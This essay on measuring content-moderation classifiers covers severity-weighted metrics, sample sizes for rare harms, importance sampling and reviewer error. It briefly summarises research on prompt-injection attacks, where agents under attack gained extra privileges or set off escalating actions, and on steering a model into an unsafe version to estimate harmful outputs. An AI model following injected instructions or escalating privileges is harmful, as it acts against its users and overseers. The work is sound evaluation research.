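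A classifier can catch a larger share of a grave category than of a milder one, yet have a smaller share of correct alarms for the grave category. Suppose a service receives 10 million messages, of which 100 are requests for CBRN weapons and 100,000 are requests for help with cheating. Its guard has the average detection rates from BELLS-O and a false positive rate of 0.1% in each category (the traffic figures and the false positive rate are invented). It catches 90.5% of the weapons requests and 65.7% of the cheating requests. But about 10,000 harmless messages also set off the weapons alarm, so fewer than 1% of those alarms are correct, compared with 87% of the cheating alarms.

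## What averaged scores hide, and whether to weight errors by severity

A company choosing between two harm classifiers will often compare their overall scores. Those scores depend on how the scores for individual harm categories are combined, and a different method can change which classifier scores higher.

### Two classifiers and three averages

A hypothetical set of 10,000 harmful messages might contain 9,900 insults and 100 death threats. Mild harm tends to be more common in practice, too. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) found that low-severity content was the most common kind of harmful content on every video platform and in every age group studied.

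| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insults caught | 9,405 of 9,900 (95%) | 8,910 of 9,900 (90%) |
| Threats caught | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Pooled recall | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Macro-averaged recall | 57.5% | 85% |

Pooled recall favours A because A catches 495 more insults than B, while B catches 60 more threats than A. The 94.3% doesn't show how well A detects threats, because it would be the same whether A's 575 misses included all 100 threats or none of them. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) makes the same point about platforms that check how often their own appeal decisions are wrong, since a pooled measurement limits the average error across the groups but not the error in any one group.

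If one missed threat counts as much as *w* missed insults, A's severity-weighted misses total 495 + 80*w* and B's total 990 + 20*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 8.25, so B is the better classifier for anyone who thinks missing one threat is at least as bad as missing nine insults.

The macro-average also implicitly weights examples. Each category supplies half of the score, so each threat counts as much as 99 insults. If the test set had only ten threats, each would count as much as 990 insults. These weights depend only on how many examples of each category the test set contains, not on any judgement about severity.

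These figures leave out false alarms. B may catch more threats only because its developer set a lower threshold for them, in which case A could catch up by lowering its own. A fair comparison also needs the false positive rate for each category.

### Averages in published benchmarks

Real scores can differ nearly as much. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on 1,400 texts, most of which broke several rules at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a pooled F1 of 0.79 but a macro-averaged F1 of 0.54. The labels ranged from insults, with 575 examples, to drug abuse, with 34. The paper concludes that models flag frequent violations and overlook rare ones.

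The result is less informative about grave violations. The five rarest labels (drug abuse, age, disability, body-shaming and socioeconomic class) make up about a tenth of all the labels but 42% of the macro-average. In a macro-average of recall, one missed case of body-shaming would lower a model's score 2.8 times as much as one missed case of graphic violence, which has 123 examples, even though body-shaming isn't obviously worse.

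The word "weighted" can also mislead. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) compares guard models by "weighted F1", which gives more weight to classes with more samples. The paper's reason is that harmless requests are the most frequent in practice and that blocking them makes a chatbot less useful. This is a sensible concern, but the weighting makes rare classes count for less, and a reader interested in rare, severe harms would want them to count for more.

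Even with only one category, the average depends on what counts as one item. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) rescored TS-Guard, a guard model that checks each step an AI agent proposes before the agent takes it. The data had 731 steps from 197 interactions. The 72 harmful interactions averaged 7.3 steps, and the 125 harmless ones averaged 1.65. The same guard decisions gave an F1 of 0.902 when every step counted equally and 0.719 when every interaction did.

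Most of this drop comes from the mix of items. Unsafe steps were 72% of all steps, but harmful interactions were only 37% of all interactions, and F1 falls when positives become rarer. A program that flagged everything would score 0.836 by step and, by the same arithmetic, about 0.53 by interaction, so TS-Guard's lead over that program is larger by interaction. Its balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and the share of safe items it lets through) rose slightly, from 0.754 by step to 0.776 by interaction. Together, the step-level F1 of 0.902 and balanced accuracy of 0.754 imply that TS-Guard flagged about 97% of unsafe steps and 46% of safe ones, a false-alarm rate that can't be seen from F1 alone.

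If a moderation test counts each message as one item, a single abusive conversation of 50 messages has as much influence on the score as 50 separate death threats.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. For platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, Article 42 adds a breakdown by official EU language. Neither article requires error rates by category of harm. A platform could satisfy the wording of both with one pooled figure per language, and classifier A would look excellent on that measure.

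The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) warn that platforms could pick whichever metric suits them best, such as plain accuracy, which would be high even for a platform that removed nothing. They argue that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall, partly for legal reasons. Removing a lawful post interferes with freedom of expression, and leaving up hate speech fails to protect the people it targets from discrimination. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both freedoms, and a single number can't show whether a platform removes too much or too little. The same reasoning supports separate figures for each category, since a platform could remove too much nudity and too few threats.

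Since July 2025, platforms have had to use the common templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). The templates include tables where platforms count government orders and users' notices by category of illegal content. A separate section covers automated moderation and its accuracy.

The first reports on these templates cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the reports from the eight largest social media platforms and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight. Some platforms' reports didn't match their entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. X typically took a month to send a decision to that database. Outsiders trying to calculate error rates by category would first have to find out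 which counts were right.

### Formulas that include severity

The most direct approach is to add up what the errors cost. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, start from this sum, which leaves out any costs that even a perfect classifier would incur:

total cost = (cost of a miss × misses) + (cost of a false alarm × false alarms)

They then turn it into a score between 0 and 1, which they call weighted accuracy:

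weighted accuracy = (*w* × harmful items caught + (1 − *w*) × harmless items passed) / (*w* × harmful items + (1 − *w*) × harmless items)

Here *w* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a miss plus the cost of a false alarm. In their example, 20 of 100 items are positive and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, so *w* is 0.9. A classifier that never flags anything is 80% accurate. Another catches 15 of the 20 positives with 30 false alarms and is 65% accurate. Their weighted accuracies are about 31% and 71%, so the second classifier ranks higher. It also has the lower total cost, 75 compared with 180, if each false alarm costs 1.

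If every miss is equally serious, weighted accuracy always ranks classifiers in the same order as the total harm from their errors. Misses in some harm categories are more serious than in others, so a moderation team would need a separate weight for misses in each category. The score also changes with the share of harmful items in the test set, so results from two test sets are comparable only if the shares match or someone adjusts the weights.

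Two simpler measures come from robotics. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, gives a path deviation a cost of 1, a near-miss 5 and a collision 25. High-severity recall is the recall on events that cost 5 or more. The cost detection rate is the share of the total cost that the classifier intercepts:

cost detection rate = 1 − (cost of missed failures / cost of all failures)

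With a weight of 25 for a threat and 1 for an insult, classifier A would have a weighted detection rate of 79.9% and B 88.0%. Their high-severity recalls would be 20% and 80%. High-severity recall is easier to understand, but it ignores insults.

Both measures can improve even if the classifier gets no better at detecting danger. In Ferzana's tests, training one model with severity weights raised high-severity recall from 85.1% to 98.5%, but the false positive rate rose from 14.3% to 33.3%. At matched false positive rates, severity weighting had a much smaller advantage, 98.6% against 98.4%. The main simulation produced no collisions, so the collision weight of 25 never affected its results.

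On social media, the harm of a post may also depend on how many people see it. Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, describe a measure from their work at Facebook called the "prevalence of bad experiences", which counts how often users see posts that break the rules. They suggest refining it by severity, so that a fully nude photo counts for more than a partly nude one. One way to write this is:

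severity-adjusted prevalence = sum of (views × severity) for all violating posts / all views

This measures what is left after moderation, so it falls when a service removes harmful posts faster. But it suits public posts better than private threats. An insult of severity 1 that 10,000 people see adds 10,000 to the sum, while a death threat of severity 25 that only its target sees adds 25. Halevy and colleagues add that grave, rare problems such as child safety can't be measured by prevalence at all. They describe a substitute, the share of enforcement actions that began with an AI system's detection. That share can be very high even when a service misses most of the abuse, because abuse that nobody finds leads to no action.

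### Severity scores in AI safety benchmarks

Most severity scores in AI safety apply to a chatbot's answers, not to a classifier's misses. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, uses this formula:

harm = hazard level × refusal switch × (usability + new risk) / 8

The question's hazard level runs from 1 to 5. The switch is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. Usability runs from 1 to 4, as does new risk, which is how much the answer adds to what the user could already do. A vague, unhelpful answer to a level 5 question scores 1.25, while a complete and novel answer to a level 2 question scores 2. The formula could also score the harmful answers that an output guard misses, and unlike BELLS-O, it would distinguish useless weapons recipes from working ones.

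Other benchmarks use a plain scale. For *MME-Safety* (2026), which tests models on combinations of text and images, GPT-4o rated each item's severity from 0 to 10, with 7 to 10 reserved for lethal or catastrophic harm. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has seven levels, with death at 7 and bankruptcy at 6. Such scales work well for sorting, but averaging them is riskier because a death on the seven-level scale then counts as only a sixth worse than a bankruptcy.

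In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) used fixed severity tiers with wider gaps, weighting each error 10, 5, 4, 2 or 1, and reported the severity-weighted risk per 100 calls. The study tested voice agents on phone calls in which the caller's tone or a background noise changes what the agent should do. For example, a medical monitor beeps while a customer agrees to have the electricity cut off.

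Evaluators can use a severity scale without reducing the results to an average, as OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) shows. The paper sorts unsafe answers into four levels, from negligible to high, according to how bad the content is and how likely it is to cause real harm. It reports the severity of failures alongside their frequency, so readers can distinguish a model with rare but severe failures from one with frequent mild ones.

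### How much the weights matter

Weighting errors by severity sometimes changes the score very little. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) weights its 150 questions about British building rules 3, 2 or 1 according to the safety consequences of a wrong answer. Weighting changed the system's error rate by about 4% in relative terms, which was within the margin of uncertainty. The largest possible change with those weights and questions was about 17%.

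Weights change an error rate only if the errors are concentrated in the heavier or the lighter items. He's system was wrong about equally often on both, so this result doesn't show that weighting is pointless. Classifier A, by contrast, misses 5% of insults and 80% of threats, so He's weights would raise its overall miss rate from 5.8% to 7.2%, an increase of about a quarter.

*IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark that measures harm from advice that chatbots leave out, uses severity weights from 1 to 4, and its main findings hold with and without them. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tests systems that answer questions about medical images and measures how much of the workload they could handle while keeping errors below a set limit. Replacing equal weights with weights of 1, 3 and 9 left the ranking of the methods almost unchanged, but on one dataset it cut the workload they could handle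 by roughly half. A hospital could therefore have ignored the weights when choosing a method, but not when deciding how much work to hand over.

A ranking is more likely to flip when one classifier is better on mild harms and the other on severe ones, as with A and B. The next table shows the severity-weighted recall of A and B under several published sets of weights, using only the ratio of the heaviest weight to the lightest. The ratio of 24 comes from *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice that weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24.

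| What the weights were made for | Heaviest ÷ lightest | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building rules | 3 | 92.8% | 89.7% |
| Omitted medical advice | 4 | 92.1% | 89.6% |
| Dangerous science questions | 5 | 91.4% | 89.5% |
| Medical images | 9 | 88.8% | 89.2% |
| Voice agents | 10 | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Medical consultations | 24 | 80.4% | 88.0% |
| Robot navigation | 25 | 79.9% | 88.0% |

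Three sets of weights favour A and four favour B. None was made for insults and death threats, so we can't tell from the table which classifier is better. The table does show that careful researchers choose ratios both above and below 8.25.

### Who sets the weights

These ratios have different origins. Ferzana calls 1, 5 and 25 a reasonable engineering judgement. *Adapt or Calibrate?* used a language model to draft the harm tiers, which the researchers then reviewed. In *First, do NOHARM*, clinical experts rated how harmful each action would be, but the multipliers 1, 8 and 24 came from a search for values that kept the ranking of models stable. A stable ranking is useful, but it is not evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

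Another option is to ask the public. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content. Each participant saw half of the types and said how much they would fine the person who posted each one and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The survey used money because a five-point scale would have made the worst harms look only slightly worse than the next worst.

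In every country, severity grew exponentially from the mildest type of harm to the gravest, so each step up the ranking multiplied it instead of adding a fixed amount. This suggests that weights of 1, 2 and 3 greatly understate the differences most people see between types. But the countries differed significantly on which types were worse, so a global platform that used one set of weights would impose some countries' rankings on the others.

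The survey is less helpful for choosing exact numbers. Some participants entered absurd amounts, including a fine of 10<sup>17</sup> dollars, so Jiang and colleagues capped the highest 5% of answers. They also rescaled each person's answers to the same range. Both steps are reasonable, but they affect how much worse the gravest harms appear than the rest, which is what a severity weight is meant to measure. Participants were also judging a post they imagined seeing, whereas the harm from missing a death threat depends on what happens to its target.

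The company that runs a classifier usually sets the weights, and it has an interest in the result. A company that knew its classifier resembled A could choose a ratio of 5 and report that it had taken severity into account. Publishing the weights before the test would make this harder.

### False precision

A weighted score of 88.0% is less exact than it looks, because it depends on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of two. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a theoretical paper on how to give more say to people with more at stake in a decision, gives several reasons to distrust such numbers. Stakes can be uncertain or have several dimensions that don't convert into one another, and a sum of money can leave out dignity, rights and irreversible harm. The interviews by Scheuerman and colleagues add another dimension, the poster's intent.

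One response is to use only the order of the harms. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a method for comparing the harms in AI incidents, uses a ranking from least to most severe and gives the same result whether the top item scores 9 or 10. It also repeats the analysis with alternative rankings. An order is enough to choose a classifier if one candidate misses fewer items overall and fewer severe ones. It is not enough to choose between A and B, because A misses fewer items overall and B misses fewer threats.

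An evaluator can also average over a range of weights, as Lombardo and colleagues propose for cases where it is uncertain how bad each error is. If a team thought ratios of 5 and 25 equally likely, A would average 85.6% and B 88.8%. Or the evaluator can publish the break-even weight, stating that B is better if a missed threat is more than 8.25 times as bad as a missed insult. That statement goes no further than the data, and readers who disagree about severity can all use it.

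### Noise from a few heavy items

Weighting severe errors heavily makes a score depend on very few items. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text so that an AI agent is less likely to follow instructions hidden in it. With GPT-4o mini, the share of successful attacks fell from 48% to 40%, but episodes at the two most severe levels, in which the agent gained extra privileges or set off a chain of escalating actions, rose from one to three. Grading by severity reveals this increase, which the overall success rate hides, but the increase is only two episodes.

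The paper treats this as a real trade-off that the success rate hides. It may be one, but four episodes are very weak evidence. If the defence had no effect on grave episodes and both conditions had equally many runs, at least three of the four would occur with spotlighting 31% of the time. A severity-weighted score would have made the defence look clearly worse than no defence because of those two extra episodes.

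The same thing happens with classifiers. If the test set for B had 990 insults and ten threats, and each threat counted 25 times, catching or missing one threat would move the weighted score by two points. The weighted score's margin of error would be about five points either way, compared with about two for pooled recall. The margin of error matters more for a weighted score because weighting makes the score depend more on the category with the least data.

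### Minimum recall and the worst category

Weights also allow trade-offs that many people would reject. At a ratio of 25, catching 250 more insults makes up for missing ten more death threats. Setting the weights far enough apart can prevent this. *SkillDRE* (2026), a method for finding security risks in the add-on skills of AI agents, gives high, medium and low findings weights of 10,000, 1,000 and 10. With at most nine medium and five low findings, no reduction in less severe findings can offset an additional finding of higher severity.

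Strict priority of this kind works badly for moderation at scale. With 9,900 insults, a threat would need a weight above 9,900. A classifier that caught 81% of threats and no insults would then beat B, which catches 80% of threats and 90% of insults.

Reporting the worst category's score avoids weights. A would score 20% and B 80%. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) applies a version of this rule to single answers. Several AI judges score an answer on seven kinds of harm, and the answer is classed as critical if any score reaches 0.4. The paper also calculates a weighted sum but uses it only to rank answers and summarise results.

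Using a classifier's detection rate in its worst category as the headline figure has two drawbacks. First, the worst category may be a mild one. The blind spots in BELLS-O were mostly in manipulation and in cheating and spam, so a developer who wanted a better headline figure would have to improve detection of plagiarised essays before detection of nerve gas content. Second, the lowest measured rate is too low on average, because it tends to come from a category where chance lowered the result. If a classifier's true detection rate were 80% in each of 11 categories, its lowest measured rate would average between 73% and 74% with 100 test items per category, and about 65% with 20.

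A minimum recall for each category deals with the first drawback, since the minimum can be higher for more severe harms. A service might require 75% for threats and 60% for insults, which would rule out A and accept B. This is close to what *The Axiom of Consent* calls a side constraint, a limit that no gain elsewhere can justify breaking, and the paper holds that weighting can't replace such limits. A company can use both by discarding every classifier that falls below a minimum and then choosing the one with the lowest severity-weighted error total from those left.

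Choosing the minimums still requires someone to judge severity. But "we catch at least three in four threats" is easier for outsiders to understand and dispute than a ratio of 8 or 24. A minimum can also be arbitrary, since a classifier at 74% fails and one at 75% passes even when the difference is within the test's margin of error.

Recall minimums also need a limit on false alarms, because a classifier that flags everything meets every minimum. For rare categories, the two requirements can conflict, as in the earlier example of threatening hate. A service that promises both 90% recall and mostly correct flags in such a category needs a classifier that separates threats from other messages much better than the one in that example.

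## How many examples it takes to measure a rare category

A service can promise 90% recall on threatening hate only if it can measure recall, and often it can't. Reviewers can count the threats it caught by reading the flagged messages, but the threats it missed are among the unflagged messages, and in a rare category almost none of those contain a threat. A service can therefore know its precision to within a few points and have very little idea of its recall.

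### The rule of three

Suppose a tester gives a classifier *n* threats and it catches every one. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of threats, a tester needs about 300 threats and no misses. BELLS-O has 100 prompts per category, so a perfect score in one category would show only that the miss rate there is below about 3%.

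If the classifier misses one threat, the test needs about 474 threats instead of 300. Good classifiers will often need the larger test, because one with a true miss rate of 1 in 200 has only a 22% chance of catching all 300.

The table shows how many messages people would have to label to find enough examples by random sampling. It uses the prevalences Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic, 0.017% for threatening hate and 1.49% for sexual content.

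| Goal | Harmful examples needed | Messages to label, threatening hate | Messages to label, sexual content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall to within 10 points, if it is near 80% | 61 | 360,000 | 4,100 |
| Recall to within 5 points, if it is near 80% | 246 | 1.4 million | 16,500 |
| Miss rate below 1%, with no misses | 300 | 1.8 million | 20,100 |
| Miss rate below 1%, with one miss | 474 | 2.8 million | 31,800 |

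At ten seconds a message, labelling 1.8 million messages would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. The same test for sexual content would take about a week and a half.

These figures hold only if the examples are independent, and examples in machine-written test sets often aren't. If a language model writes 30 variants of each of ten threats, a classifier that misses one variant will probably miss others like it. With a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same threat, the 300 examples carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. Catching all 300 would show only that the miss rate is below roughly 15%.

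### Sampling by score band

Suppose a classifier has flagged 150 messages that reviewers confirmed as threats, and has left a million messages unflagged. Reviewers label a random 10,000 of the million and find one threat. That suggests 100 missed threats in total, and a recall of 150 out of 250, or 60%. But the 95% confidence interval for missed threats runs from about 3 to 557, so recall could be as low as 21% or as high as 98%.

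Reviewers can estimate recall more precisely by sampling more heavily where misses are more likely. Suppose the classifier flags every message that scores above 0.5, and 20,000 of the unflagged messages score between 0.1 and 0.5. The reviewers label 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the 980,000 that score below 0.1. They find 20 threats in the upper band and none in the lower. Since they labeled a quarter of the upper band, they estimate that it contains about 80 missed threats. If the lower band contained none, recall would be about 65%, with an interval of roughly 56% to 75%.

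The lower band is the weak point because, by the rule of three, finding no threats in a sample of 5,000 messages still allows up to 588 among the band's 980,000. Recall would then be only 18%. To lower that limit to 30 threats, the reviewers would have to label about 98,000 messages from the band. So sampling by score band works well only if there is some other reason to think very few threats get very low scores.

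Sampling from bands based on the classifier's own scores may miss some threats, because a polite threat with no violent words is the kind of message a classifier would score near zero. Similarly, Markov and colleagues tested their labellers' recall on messages that the model had scored above 50%, so their check could not find threats that both the model and the labellers had missed. One way around this is to form the bands using something other than the classifier under test, such as user reports or a different model's scores.

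### Importance sampling and rare answers

Importance sampling generalises this idea. The tester selects items by any rule that favours likely positives, then weights each positive by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the example above, a threat in the upper band had a weight of 4, and one in the lower band would have had a weight of 196. The estimate is unbiased as long as every item had some chance of selection.

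Researchers have begun to apply the method to language models, whose harmful answers can be as rare as threats in a service's traffic. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) looks for inputs that make a chosen output more likely, then reweights them. Its tests used outputs so rare that plain sampling with the same amount of computation would usually have found none.

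Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the request fixed and estimate how often a model's answers to it are harmful. They first make an unsafe version of the model. To do this, they change its internal activity while it writes, much as Karne did with Qwen Guard, but using the average difference between unsafe and safe examples. The unsafe version gives harmful answers much more often. Each harmful answer then gets a weight, which is the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would:

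estimated probability of harm = sum of the weights of the harmful answers / number of answers sampled

In an invented example, 100 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and those 100 have an average weight of 0.0005. The estimated rate of harmful answers is then 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a plain sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

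If the two versions differ too much, a few answers with huge weights can dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the unsafe version with the original, or switch back to the original partway through an answer. They search for the settings that should make the estimates vary least. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to produce matching estimates.

The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' safeguards. When Llama 3.1 (the 8-billion-parameter version) answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each, it produced at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

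An AI judge decided which answers were harmful. With so many answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of the requests. The judge seems to have been more accurate than that, because a false positive rate of about one in 50,000 would be enough to produce every alarm for Olmo 3. At that rate, false alarms would account for only about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points, unless the judge made more mistakes on Llama's answers.

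Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an exact estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how a model will behave with real users. The researchers report better predictions for new requests when they extrapolate from estimates for many requests at once.

All of this measures the chatbot, not its guard. A tester could estimate how often both fail together by counting only the harmful answers that the guard lets through. Simply trying to provoke failures can't produce that estimate, because finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

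### What platforms can report about child safety

Halevy and colleagues wrote in 2020 that prevalence could not measure severe, rare problems such as child safety. They didn't show the arithmetic, but a simple example illustrates the problem. If one view in a million on a social network shows child exploitation, a random sample of 100,000 views has about a 90% chance of containing none. A sample with none would show only that the true rate is below about one in 33,000. If the rate became ten times higher, a sample of the same size would probably still contain no more than two cases.

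Meta's enforcement reports have given an upper limit instead of an estimate for some rare categories. In the early 2020s, for example, they put terrorist content at no more than about 0.05% of views on Facebook. A sample of 6,000 views with no violations would be enough to support that limit. This is an honest way to report a null result, but it can't show whether the content is becoming less common.

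For child exploitation, companies mostly publish counts, such as items removed and reports sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. US law requires them to report apparent abuse material they know about. A rising count could mean more abuse or better detection, and nobody can tell which without an estimate of how much goes undetected. Even a good estimate of prevalence would be hard to interpret. Halevy and colleagues warn that prevalence can rise in the days after a service catches a batch of harmful posts, because the most determined offenders change their methods.

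### OpenAI's estimates for suicide and psychosis

Some severe categories are rare as a share of traffic but common in absolute terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so the suicide figure comes to over a million people.

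The shares are lower for messages, with 0.05% showing explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% showing possible signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can have a large effect on its estimates. It says the estimates may change substantially as it refines its definitions and methods, and later figures may not be comparable with these. OpenAI also says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

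A standard correction shows how much those false positives could matter:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The next table applies it to the 0.15% figure. The table assumes that 0.15% is the raw share of users flagged, that recall is 80%, and that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. The recall and the false positive rates are invented.

| False positive rate | True share of users | People per week |
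| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.175% | 1.4 million |
| 0.05% | 0.125% | 1.0 million |
| 0.10% | 0.063% | 0.5 million |

All three false positive rates would look excellent in a benchmark, but the estimated number of people at risk varies almost threefold between them. OpenAI published neither the recall nor the false positive rate of its measurement, and it may already have corrected for errors. The figure of one million is therefore best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

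OpenAI also tests how well ChatGPT responds to such users, using conversations selected for their difficulty. On more than 1,000 of these about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader found that the updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's policies 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Hard cases are an efficient way to compare two models because failures are frequent enough to count. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI could reweight the results to estimate the rates in ordinary traffic only if it knew how likely each kind of conversation was to be included in the test.

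Disagreement between experts also limits how precisely a rare failure can be measured. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. When experts disagree about a quarter of the responses, no number of test conversations can establish a failure rate of 1%, because the measured rate depends on which expert does the rating.

### Examples that testers may not collect

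For some categories, testers can't lawfully assemble 300 examples. Halevy and colleagues note that sharing a dataset of child exploitation images is illegal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that making or possessing such images in the UK was a crime even for developers and child protection groups. They could not test directly whether an AI model would produce the images, so most companies used what AISI calls "indirect and imperfect methods".

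A company might test one classifier on adult pornography and another on ordinary pictures of children, and treat an image as abuse if both flag it. If each catches 95% of its own test images, the pair should catch between 90% and 95% of abuse images. This estimate holds only if both classifiers work as well on real abuse images as on the substitutes, which the company can't check.

The UK has begun to change this. Since June 29, 2026, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has allowed ministers to create a legal defence for people they authorise to test technology. Ministers can charge fees, attach conditions and make it an offence to break them. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the government named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, as possible testers. The power also covers extreme pornography and intimate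 images shared without consent. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) adds advice on grooming techniques to the list.

The Act does not itself authorise anyone. Ministers must first make regulations, which need Parliament's approval, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). They must then authorise each tester.

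The defence also covers only tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material, so a developer could find out how often an image generator's safeguards fail. It does not obviously cover a test of recall, such as how many existing abuse images a social network's classifier catches. Stanford researchers have asked the US Congress for a similar protection so that companies can test their models without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

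With weapons, the main obstacle is security. A proper test of an output guard would need several hundred answers that would help someone build a weapon, and a file of them would be dangerous if it leaked. US law also restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, even when its writer never had access to government secrets. Public tests therefore use substitutes. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, released in 2024 to test what language models know, covers knowledge close to the dangerous kind, and its makers removed the most sensitive questions.

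Substitutes could bias a guard's measured recall upward if they are blunt requests for a weapon, or downward if they are harmless textbook material, which a guard may be right to let through. Companies and governments can run more realistic tests in private, but outsiders then have to trust the results.

### People miss rare targets too

Every estimate of recall so far has assumed that people label the messages correctly. Experiments on visual search suggest that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target.

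Even trained experts miss more targets when the targets are rare. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe gave radiologists a set of mammograms in which half the cases had cancer, and the radiologists missed 12% of the cancers. When the researchers mixed the same cases into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, radiologists missed 30%.

If text labellers behave similarly, they would make a classifier look better than it is. If the reviewers who found one threat in 10,000 unflagged messages overlook 30% of threats, the best estimate of the classifier's misses rises from 100 to 143, and its estimated recall falls from 60% to 51%.

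False alarms by reviewers distort the estimate even more. If the reviewers also marked two harmless messages as threats, the estimate would be 300 misses and a recall of 33%. This error is easy to fix because a second person can reread the three marked messages, whereas finding threats that the reviewers overlooked would mean rereading the other 9,997.

Rarity can also lead people to apply a category more broadly. In experiments that David Levari and colleagues published in 2018, volunteers judged whether faces were threatening. As the researchers showed fewer threatening faces, the volunteers began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless. The results may differ from Wolfe's because his volunteers were looking for a definite object, while Levari's were judging borderline cases. Labelling threats involves both tasks, so it isn't clear which bias would be larger.

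A service can measure its reviewers' errors by planting messages whose correct label it already knows. Airport security software does this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. If a service added 200 known threats to the 10,000 messages and the reviewers found 140, their recall would be about 70%, give or take six points. Planting also makes threats less rare, which should help reviewers overlook fewer of them. But the planted threats have to be as hard to spot as the ones the classifier missed, because reviewers tested only on blunt threats will seem more reliable than they are.

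## Changing the cost of errors in training

Standard training penalizes a missed death threat and a false alarm about a joke equally. Cost-sensitive learning weights the two errors differently, either while the classifier learns or afterwards, when the developer sets its threshold. It is an attractive way to improve detection of severe harms because it needs no new examples.

### The threshold that minimises cost

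Suppose a classifier gives a message a probability *p* of being a threat, and the probability is accurate. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper whenever *p* is above this threshold:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the usual default. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01. The Jigsaw comment containing "kill" in the earlier example scored 0.19, so flagging it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

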